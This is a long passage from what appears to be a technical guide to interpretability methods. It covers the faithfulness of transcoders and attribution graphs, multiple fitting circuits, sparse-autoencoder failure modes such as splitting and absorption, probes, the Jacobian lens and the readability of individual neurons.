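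Per-layer transcoders can learn structure that the model doesn't have. Olah (2025) gives an example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, a note he describes as very preliminary. He trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input separately. About 5% of the training examples were the same vector, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that vector because using one active feature is sparser than using three. The layer itself processes the vector like any other.

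A small change to the input shows the difference. If the first entry falls from 1 to 0.9, the true layer lowers only the first output, while a feature that recognises the whole vector lowers all three. The Jacobian, the matrix of these sensitivities, therefore helps to distinguish mechanisms that give the same output. Olah added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians, which removed the false feature but left some others slightly distorted. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition blurs their Jacobians. He also notes that a transcoder has limited room to diverge when it must predict the model's state after every layer.

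In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) applied the Jacobian test to real models. In 13 public transcoders, they found many features that were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies often made up around half of all feature activations. The copies accounted for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, and the remaining features matched the MLP's Jacobian poorly.

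Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only the neuron copies correspond to something stable in the MLP, but their comparison of training runs supports this less well for large dictionaries. With 32,000 features, about 9,800 had a close match in a run with another random seed, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With a million features, 22,000 had a close match and 10,500 of those were copies, so about half of the recurring features were not copies.

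Another replacement model used each layer's most active neurons and a trained linear correction. It reconstructed MLP outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. The correction was trained partly to match those predictions, which gave this model an advantage over ordinary transcoders. Still, low reconstruction error is not enough to show that a graph is faithful. If a candidate feature closely copies a neuron, the researcher can ablate that neuron in the original model without relying on the transcoder.

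### Comparing per-layer and cross-layer graphs

Because the two kinds of transcoder tend to fail in different ways, it is worth tracing the same prompt with both.

| Intermediate feature | Reasonable reading | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| In both graphs | The step is probably not specific to one type of transcoder | Test it by intervention |
| In the per-layer graph only | The cross-layer transcoder may have skipped it, or the per-layer one invented it | Change it between the layers in the original model |
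| In the cross-layer graph only | A per-layer feature may be missing or split | Look for related features and large error nodes |
| In neither | The model may not use the step, or both dictionaries may lack a feature for it | Search with a residual-stream SAE or a probe |

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed a case of the second kind. In the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through several layers. The simpler cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange, so it is unfaithful if the exchange also happens in the model.

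The Dallas example needs a similar qualification because the training of cross-layer transcoders favours shortcuts. Part of the direct path from Dallas to Austin may be a two-step computation collapsed into one, so the existence of the path through Texas is more informative than the relative strength of the direct path.

### Features that enter and leave

A graph can also go wrong because an intervention changes which features are active. Li studied this in pairs of TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers. Suppose an SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the third feature replaces the second. The second feature's activation falls from 3.0 to zero, and the third's rises from zero to 2.9. An ordinary attribution graph instead predicts that the second feature's activation will fall to 2.8.

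On five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the TopK rule selected in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. The features that entered or left the selection accounted for most of the change in activations. Li's margin graph accounts for this by adding the predicted change to the score of every feature, including inactive ones, and then applying the TopK rule again. On one pair for Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where predicting no change would give an error of 1.

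Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li inserted the predicted activations into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The true effect of an intervention on this preference averaged 0.237 logits. The ordinary graph's predictions were off by 0.146 logits on average. The margin graph's were off by 0.285, a larger error than predicting no change would give.

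Swapping one feature for another changes the SAE's reconstruction much more than it changes the model's own activation, because the unreconstructed part of the activation also changes and cancels the excess. Li's test left out this cancellation by holding the unreconstructed part at its old value. Many of the switches between features are therefore side effects of the dictionary's cutoff. A researcher who sees a feature disappear after an intervention shouldn't conclude that the model has lost the information.

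Li obtained these results with SAEs and did not test transcoders. The ordinary graph's error also depends on the rule for selecting active features. It was only 0.075 on a pair of ReLU SAEs, whose features do not compete for places. When testing only a few interventions, rerunning the model is faster than computing the margin graph.

The cutoff also explains some of the disagreement between graphs from different training seeds. Li rewrote each feature from one seed as a combination of features from another and checked how much of the first seed's graph this reproduced. On a scale where 1 means exact reproduction, the result was 0.85 using all of the other seed's features but 0.47 using only its active ones. Restoring the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of that drop, while restoring a random tenth recovered 11%. Before treating a feature's absence from a second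 graph as a failed replication, a researcher should check the scores of inactive features and look for combinations of features that match it.

### When several circuits fit

Even if an explanation agrees perfectly with the model, others might fit equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons so that it was small enough to check exhaustively. They found 85 different subsets of the network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a series of logic gates in an average of 535.8 ways, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

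Intervention tests did not show which of two XOR algorithms a network used. Méloux and colleagues searched the network for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total, for which swapping the neurons' values between inputs had exactly the predicted effect on the output.

The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but using more than four functions didn't clearly reduce it further. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, which might narrow the possible explanations more, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

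One pragmatic reply is that an explanation that predicts and controls the model's behaviour may be good enough, even if others would do as well. This is adequate for steering a model, but not for testing whether it has a particular intermediate state, because rival explanations can differ on whether that state exists. Choosing the simplest circuit is not much better, because a difference of one neuron is a poor reason to prefer one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues suggest using several kinds of test, and stricter criteria that require an explanation to also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

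Another reply is that different circuits may each capture part of one mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed in structure, but connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small transformers trained to use two separate rules, so they can find at least some differences. However, these circuits connect whole attention heads and MLP layers, so they could miss differences between features inside them.

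This reply may not hold in general. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect several circuits with little overlap. With enough small contributions, different subsets will have nearly the same sum, and the model's answer won't change if its lead over the alternatives is larger than the difference between the sums.

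Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured the overlap directly for small groups of neurons. Each question required the model to find an intermediate answer first. In one about *The Lion King*, for example, it had to identify Simba before it could answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons per question and tested all 4,096 subsets, replacing their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate one ("Simba" in this example). Among the questions where replacing all 12 made the model prefer the intermediate answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each have the same effect in 3 of 10 questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Such alternatives seemed to be rarer when the model was confident.

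Yavuz also found 12 neurons that passed the usual controls without carrying anything specific to the question. Zeroing them cut a model's lead for the right answer on questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. A candidate feature for Texas should also pass this replacement control, meaning that replacing its activation with its value on a prompt about Oakland should have about as much effect as setting it to zero.

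A researcher testing for one representation doesn't need to identify a unique circuit. If the answer depends on the state, replacing Texas with California should change the capital the model gives, whatever other features the circuit includes. But if a circuit that doesn't use the state predicts the same results for every intervention the researcher can make, the researcher can't tell which kind of circuit the model uses.

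## Interpreting a search that finds no single matching feature

If a researcher searches a dictionary for a feature that represents the speaker's anger and no feature passes the tests, the model may still represent that anger. The dictionary may split the representation across several features, merge it with something else or leave it out.

The first thing to check is whether a linear probe can read anger from the same activations. If it can, the researcher can work out where the dictionary put the information. An SAE splits an activation x into

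x = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c + e

where e is the reconstruction error. A linear probe takes the dot product of x with a direction θ, so its score splits in the same way:

θ·x = z₁(θ·d₁) + z₂(θ·d₂) + … + θ·c + θ·e

Suppose angry messages score 4.0 higher on the probe than calm ones on average. If one feature contributes 3.5 of that difference, the search missed it, perhaps because of a badly chosen threshold. If twenty features contribute 0.15 each, the dictionary spreads most of the information across them. If the error term contributes 3.0, the dictionary leaves most of the information out. This breakdown may be misleading if the probe also responds to rudeness or other things that go with anger.

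### Board games, where the answer is known

Nobody has a list of the features a language model's dictionary should contain, but board games come close to providing one. Small transformers trained only on lists of chess or Othello moves represent the state of the board, which linear probes can read from their activations. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and measured how much of the board state the SAEs recovered.

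Coverage is the F1 score of the single feature that best detects a fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", averaged over all the facts. For board reconstruction, 1,000 games were used to find every feature with a precision of at least 0.95 for some fact. In 1,000 other games, that fact was then predicted whenever any of its features was active. Shi and colleagues report the best results for chess.

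| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| SAEs | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAEs on a randomised model | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A search for single features would have missed much of a board that the model clearly represents, but groups of narrow features recovered most of it. For example, a feature for a common arrangement of pieces has high precision for several facts about the board but low recall for each. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* reports a best reconstruction score of 0.95 on Othello, which is below the probes' score.

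Some of the low scores reflect the model rather than the SAEs. Probes scored below 0.95 on 6 of 15 strategic concepts in chess, and the SAEs also did worst on those. High scores can also mislead. At layer 1, where probes find little information about the board, SAEs reached a reconstruction score of 0.52, but only 0.01 when pieces still on their starting squares were excluded.

These SAEs date from 2024, and newer designs may do better. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a thesis on 6 × 6 Othello, reports that the model predicted legal moves with 99.3% to 99.6% accuracy with the dictionaries and 99.62% without them. But it scores each feature by how well simple rules about the game predict when the feature is active, which doesn't show how much of the board the dictionaries recover. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) still used the 2024 scores to choose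 among SAEs for an Othello model.

### Concepts the dictionary never learned

A dictionary may be too small to have a feature for the concept, or the concept may rarely appear in its training text. In the board-game study, SAEs with 8,192 features recovered more of the board than those with 4,096, although the usual reconstruction measures did not distinguish the two sizes.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain which concepts a small dictionary should miss. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" features. Under some further conditions, they prove that a dictionary of m features with suitable sparsity recovers every atomic feature whose frequency p satisfies

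p ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant and T(m) is the combined frequency of all atomic features beyond the m most common. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so larger dictionaries add rarer concepts and keep the common ones. In their experiments, about 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in each of five larger ones, up to 131,072. They tested this only on embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so it may not hold for residual streams.

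If the search failed because the dictionary was too small or the concept was too rare in its training text, a matching feature should appear in a larger dictionary or in one trained on text where the concept is more common. A small dictionary can also merge the concept with a correlated one. The best candidate then has high recall but low precision, as when a search for anger finds a feature that is also active for rudeness.

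### Splitting

Feature splitting occurs when several narrower features together cover a concept. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for features that detect a token's first letter in public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. One SAE had a feature for lower-case "l" and another for capital "L". To find such splits, they fitted probes on one feature, then two, and so on up to 15, and counted a split whenever adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second feature clearly raised F1 for L but hardly changed it for N.

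Ameisen and colleagues give their "during" test as an example of splitting. They found no feature that was active on all twelve test prompts, each of which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and features tended to be less general in larger dictionaries. The test is strict, since a feature active on 90% of such prompts would have a 28% chance of being active on all twelve (0.9¹² = 0.28).

The model raises the same logit on all twelve prompts, so features that are active in different contexts can still have the same effect. Researchers can therefore recognise splitting by looking for candidate features that are active on different prompts but whose decoder directions promote the same words or contribute to the same probe.

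Feature splitting doesn't establish that the model itself makes these finer distinctions, because splitting can lower the training loss even when there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues showed this with synthetic data drawn from two clusters in 100 dimensions, where a dictionary of 1,000 features had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

### Absorption

In absorption, a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, describes the result as a feature for "B except A", such as mammals except pigs.

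The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let g be the direction for "starts with S" and s the direction for the word "short", perpendicular and both of length 1. On the token "short", the model's activation is g + s. A dictionary with separate features for g and s must activate both, for a total feature activation of 2. If the second feature's direction is g + s instead, that feature alone reconstructs the model's activation, for a total of 1. Even if every direction must have length 1, the total is √2, or about 1.4. The "starts with S" feature can then stay inactive on "short" and still activate on "snake".

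Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma 2 2B. One feature detected tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its cosine similarity with a probe for S was about a fifth of the main feature's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the letter S by more than 6 logits, while no other feature had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the feature, ablating it had no significant effect.

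"A is for Absorption" reports absorption in every SAE tested. In some, it affected about a third of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The true rate may be higher, because the paper counts only cases where the main features were completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominated. The thresholds for this count were set by hand. The tests covered only which letter a token starts with, so the rate for concepts like anger is unknown.

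A precise feature that misses some cases for no apparent reason is the first sign of absorption. The researcher can confirm it by checking whether a more specific feature supplies the missing part of the probe's score in those cases. For example, an anger feature might be inactive on angry refund requests because a feature for refund requests already includes anger, so someone monitoring only the anger feature would miss those customers.

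### Whether a larger dictionary restores the general feature

It can be worth looking for a missing general feature in a larger dictionary, because Peng and colleagues predict that general features lost to splitting should eventually return as dictionaries grow. For example, a dictionary with room for only one feature learns "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and the general feature disappears. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

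The table shows how well the best feature for inputs that begin with "a" covered four two-letter beginnings in their experiments with Google's gemini-embedding-2.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

But the largest dictionary could also use 128 features per input, compared with 32 for the two smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, the dip disappeared. So the dip seems to come mainly from too strict a limit on active features, not from the size of the dictionary. Such a limit might also explain why larger dictionaries had features that were less general in the "during" test and more absorption in the first-letter test. To find a missing general feature, it makes sense to try a less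 sparse dictionary as well as a larger one.

### Information in the reconstruction error

A dictionary's omissions are partly systematic. Shi and colleagues cite a study of public SAEs in which a linear function of the activation predicted the squared size of the reconstruction error with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors in the same contexts as smaller ones. A concept that matters mainly in those contexts could therefore be missing from all of them.

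A small overall error doesn't rule this out, because a direction's variance is a poor guide to its effect on the output. In one experiment, an ordinary dictionary used 593 features for a direction that had no effect on the output after the first token, while a dictionary trained to preserve the model's output used two. In another, a component with only 6% to 7% of the variance of a concept's vector had most of the effect. Replacing it with another concept's component put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while replacing the rest of the vector did so in 5%.

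To check whether the dictionary has omitted the information, the researcher can train the same kind of probe separately on the activations, the reconstructions and the errors. If the probes work on the activations and errors but fail on the reconstructions, the dictionary has left the information out, and no grouping of its features will recover it.

### Representations that are not one direction

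A concept may also need more than one dimension. Suppose a model places the days of the week at equal distances around a circle. A direction that points at Wednesday gives a score of 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative scores for the other four days. A feature with this direction and a threshold of 0.7 is active only for Wednesday. Seven such features, one for each day, cover the whole circle, but a search for a single feature that tracks the day of the week finds nothing.

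Shi and colleagues report circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the part of a layer's activation on the circle had most of the effect of replacing the whole activation. But a clear circle doesn't prove that the model uses it. GPT-2 small has one for days, yet answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

Models can also represent counts along a curve. In a 2025 study, a model represented the number of characters in a line of text along a curve in a few dimensions, and each dictionary feature covered one stretch of it. In a later study of Llama 3.1 8B, some features for years responded to the decade and others to the last digit. Allowing more features kept improving reconstructions of such curves, even when the features far outnumbered the dimensions the curves occupied.

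The researcher can look for a series of overlapping features that peak at neighbouring values of one quantity. They can then average the activations for each value and plot the averages along their main directions of variation to see whether they form a loop or a curve. In the Llama study, grouping features by how often they were active together separated the features for colours, days and temperatures, but comparing their decoder directions did not.

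Researchers still disagree about what these shapes mean. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce them if the features' activations are correlated, and they recovered curves for dates and colours from small sets of features.

### How much dictionaries from different seeds agree

Two dictionaries trained with the same model, data and settings can differ because they started from different random weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same feature in the other dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and two of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. When they trained nine Pythia dictionaries from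 different seeds, about 35% of the features in one dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Many unshared features were easy to interpret.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The two studies are hard to compare directly because Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder directions and used a different model and smaller dictionaries.

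The unstable features were mostly rare and responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the model's predictions. Unstable features from different runs also spanned similar subspaces, which suggests that the same information is divided differently in each run. But these subspaces had an effective dimension of around 60% of the full space, so their similarity is weak evidence about any one concept.

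The number of seeds a search needs depends on how often the particular feature appears across training runs, which these averages don't show. If a search uses three dictionaries, each trained with a different seed, a feature that appears in 75% of runs would be missing from all three only 1.6% of the time. A feature that appears in 5% of runs would be missing from all three 86% of the time. A failed search with three seeds is therefore good evidence against a stable feature, but almost no evidence against an unstable one.

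### Remedies and what they cost

A Matryoshka dictionary is designed to keep general features intact. Training requires its first few features to reconstruct the activation on their own, and requires the same of each larger set that includes them, up to the full dictionary. The smallest set doesn't have room for a separate feature for every word that starts with S, so training favors a general feature that covers them all.

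Shi and colleagues report that, in SAEBench, absorption got worse with size in every design except Matryoshka. Matryoshka also led on five of eight measures at 65,000 features, although its reconstruction was only average for its sparsity. A later audit found two of the eight measures unreliable, but it didn't test the absorption measure. But in one synthetic test where all concepts were equally common, Matryoshka recovered 0.03% of them, while TopK recovered 99.9%. Matryoshka's nested sets also impose a hierarchy, so finding a general feature in one doesn't prove that the model has the same hierarchy.

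Training dictionaries with several sizes and seeds multiplies the compute needed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, kept the most reproducible ones and briefly trained a new dictionary made from them. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. However, because this method favours reproducible features, it could discard the only feature for a rare concept.

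A supervised probe needs far less computation but requires labelled examples, and it can succeed even when the model hasn't learned the property being tested. In the chess study, probes on a randomised model detected castling rights with a score of 0.89, because these rights correlate with the move number and with how the moves are written. Before using a probe to show that a dictionary has missed something, the researcher should also run the probe on a randomised copy of the model.

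### Groups that can fit anything

Testing groups of features is the obvious response to splitting, but a researcher who can choose any group can fit almost any hypothesis. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features, each active on a random 10% of messages, so none is related to anger. The researcher has 20 angry and 20 calm messages. About 12% of the features, or 2,000, will be inactive on all 20 calm messages by chance (0.9²⁰ = 0.12). The best of these will typically be active on seven or eight of the angry messages, and another will be active on about half of the rest. Four or five such features will usually be enough for every angry message to activate at least one of them, while no calm message activates any.

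The group now separates angry from calm messages perfectly. On new messages, at least one of five such features would be active 41% of the time, whether the message is angry or calm (1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41). The researcher may still find a way to describe each feature as a kind of anger, such as "anger about delays", because the messages it covers will have something in common.

To guard against this, the researcher has to fix the group and its threshold before testing it on held-out prompts. It also helps to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole search, including the grouping. If groups found with shuffled labels do nearly as well on the search prompts, the original fit isn't evidence of a representation. The held-out prompts should include new topics and kinds of text, because a group can otherwise succeed by combining features that each cover one topic in the search prompts. If the model really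 does split anger across several features, the features chosen on emails about refunds and delays should still detect anger in a family argument.

### What a convincing negative result needs

The evidence required depends on how much the researcher wants to rule out.

| Negative claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| This dictionary has no single matching feature | A search of all its features on enough varied examples, with the passing score fixed in advance |
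| This dictionary doesn't capture the information | Probes succeed on the activations but fail on the reconstructions |
| The activations at this layer and position don't carry the information in readable form | Linear and simple nonlinear probes fail there, while the same method detects a comparable concept |
| The model doesn't represent the concept | The same failure at all relevant layers and positions, and behaviour that doesn't depend on the concept |

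The comparable concept in the third row is a positive control. In a search for a representation of the speaker's anger, the control could be the speaker's sadness, tested on the same kinds of text with as many examples. If the method can't find sadness either, the failure to find anger may only show that the method is too weak.

A negative result should also come with a margin of error. If a probe gets 52% of 100 balanced test messages right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 62%, so the activations could still carry useful information. With 2,500 messages, the interval would be about 50% to 54%.

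Evidence from the model's behaviour can outweigh the results of all these tests. If the model reliably answers angry and calm speakers differently when their messages match in wording, length and topic, something in its activations must distinguish them, and the search has missed it. What the search missed may represent something that accompanies anger rather than anger itself.

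## Checking the finding with other methods

A candidate feature can pass every test so far only because of a quirk of the dictionary or the prompts. A second method is useful to the extent that it would fail for different reasons. Suppose a hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, and a method gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. One positive result raises the chance to 47%. A positive result from a second, equally accurate method raises it to 88% if the two methods' errors are independent. If the two methods always make the same errors, the second result leaves the chance at 47%.

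Methods that read the same activations often share mistakes. If the angry messages in a test set all contain capitals, a feature, a probe and a written description of the activation may all reflect the capitals rather than the anger. Trying another method on those messages won't expose the problem, but trying one of the same methods on new messages might. Methods also share mistakes when a researcher uses the same prompts to choose the layer or threshold for each method.

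The most independent evidence comes from outside the activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that early training versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. For one such prompt, a tool that turns activations into text produced references to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They found training examples with prompts translated into English and answers left in the original language. A fault in the tool could not have created those examples, but only retraining without them would prove that they caused the behaviour.

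| Method | Training it needs | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples | Finds information the dictionary split up or left out | May learn a shortcut |
| Jacobian lens | A sample of text, no labels | Reads words the activation disposes the model to say | May miss content that is hard to put into a word |
| Single neurons | None | Avoids the errors of a learned dictionary | A concept may involve many neurons |
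| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the model, no labels | Can suggest content nobody was looking for | Can invent details |

### Probes against dictionaries

If the only goal is to detect something, a probe is usually the better choice, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team concluded in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025). The team tried to detect harmful intent in users' messages, including kinds of messages absent from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations did better than probes restricted to a few SAE features. Adapting the SAEs to chat data narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and the team then gave SAE research a lower priority.

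This result is unsurprising. A probe is trained directly on the labels and can use everything in the activation, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE learns its features without those labels. Similarly, in the chess models from the previous section, probes recovered almost the whole board, while single features recovered much less of it.

A more accurate detector isn't necessarily better evidence of a representation. A probe for harmful intent can combine swearing, certain topics and a pushy tone into an accurate score even if nothing in the model combines them. A feature learned without labels isn't fitted to the researcher's categories in this way, although the researcher may still have chosen it because it matched them.

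Cases where a probe and a feature disagree are the most informative, because cases where they agree can't show which one better predicts the model's behaviour. In the angry speaker example, a researcher could collect 100 new messages that only one of them classifies as angry, then check which one better predicts whether the model apologises. If the feature does, the probe may have learned something about the labels that the model doesn't use. If the probe does, the feature is probably too narrow.

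### The words an activation leads to

An earlier section ranked features by the words they promote, using the dot product uₜ · d between a token's vector and the feature's direction. This works badly in early and middle layers because it ignores everything later layers do. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to address this. Here the Jacobian describes how a small change to an activation would change the model's later state. Averaging it over many token positions gives one matrix J for each layer, and the lens scores each token as

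score(t) = uₜ · (J h)

where h is the activation. Suppose h is (1, 0) and the vector for the word "test" is (0, 1). Their dot product is 0, so the simpler method finds no connection. If later layers on average turn each unit along the first axis into an extra 0.8 along the second, J h is (1, 0.8) and the score for "test" is 0.8.

The average can be misleading when a few positions have extreme values. If nine positions have a sensitivity of 1 and one has a sensitivity of −14, the average is −0.5, the wrong sign for nine of the ten. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report an improved version called the J++ lens. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights that mostly discard groups with poor readings. In their tests, it was more reliable at finding the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning,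 though they describe this result as preliminary.

The lens doesn't use a dictionary, so its agreement with a feature can't be the result of a badly trained SAE. Both methods can still be wrong about the concept in the same way, since both are linear readings of the same activation. The lens is also biased towards words the model might say. When the model reads an angry message, a high score for "furious" is better evidence that it represents the speaker's mood than a high score for "sorry", which may only reflect the apology it is about to give.

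Failing to find the concept is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model can report and flexibly reason with are a small set on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. A representation of anger in that automatic processing could affect the reply without making the word "angry" more likely.

### Can researchers read neurons directly?

Researchers adopted dictionaries largely because neurons seemed unreadable. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows Program argued that this view was mostly mistaken. If they are right, a researcher can test many hypotheses without an SAE or transcoder and avoid the doubts about faithfulness that come with one.

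The neurons in most current models are a little more complicated than those described in the first section. Each one multiplies two readings of the stream x and adds the result along a fixed direction w:

a = SiLU(g · x) × (v · x)

contribution to the stream = a w

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first factor acts as a gate. With a gate score of 4, a second reading of 0.5 gives an activation of about 2, and a reading of −0.5 gives about −2. The neuron therefore has two "poles", meaning it can push the stream along w or in the opposite direction.

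In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of these poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Earlier work rated neurons as much less interpretable. A 2023 automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14.

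The difference comes partly from what one counts as a single job. Cammarata describes neurons that start with a narrow pattern and extend it to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might have called it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such judgements and on how many weak activations one includes.

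The essay also disputes the classic evidence for superposition. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. On this account, the original neurons were messy because the model's deep layers trained badly, not because it had too few neurons for its concepts. This is good evidence about InceptionV1, but a language model may have far more concepts.

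*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do only a few neurons matter at a time? | Remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks | The model's loss rises by 2.9% |
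| Can a description predict when a neuron is active? | A judging model separates activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Can it predict how active? | Replace strong activations with ones simulated from the description | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron |
| Can it produce new examples? | Write text designed to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

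They also traced which other neurons activated each neuron and which ones used its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered much more than the rest.

The simulation result is stronger evidence than the 95% accuracy because it measures whether the description captures what the neuron contributes to the model. Random text is also an easy comparison. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage in 1,000, a judge with 95% accuracy would have a precision below 2% on ordinary text. The simulation covers only strong activations, where descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues argue that these activations matter most to the model. The small rise in loss supports that argument, though loss could still rise sharply on a rare task without changing the average much.

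testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a related objection. Researchers mainly want interpretability to anticipate behaviour in unusual situations, so a description that works on familiar text may be of limited use. The post proposes trying jailbreaks, random words, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests a useful minimum standard: an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

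Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute as well as what activates them, by applying the Jacobian lens to each neuron's output direction. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both in texts about the author of the fourth Gospel and in texts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, and its automatic description doesn't mention "John". In their sample, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer.

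This explains why some neurons seem polysemantic, but it makes the neuron a poor match for a representation of the apostle. Similarly, a neuron that promotes "sorry" after both complaints and bad news would have one clear effect without representing the speaker's anger. A researcher needs to know both what activates a neuron and what effect it has.

The case for dictionaries is strongest in the residual stream, which has no neurons. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues that the stream has to compress many concepts into few dimensions, while MLP layers have more room and compressing concepts there would cause too much interference. If this is right, neurons may be good units for studying what an MLP layer computes, while a residual-stream SAE remains useful for finding what the stream carries, including information that attention heads moved there.

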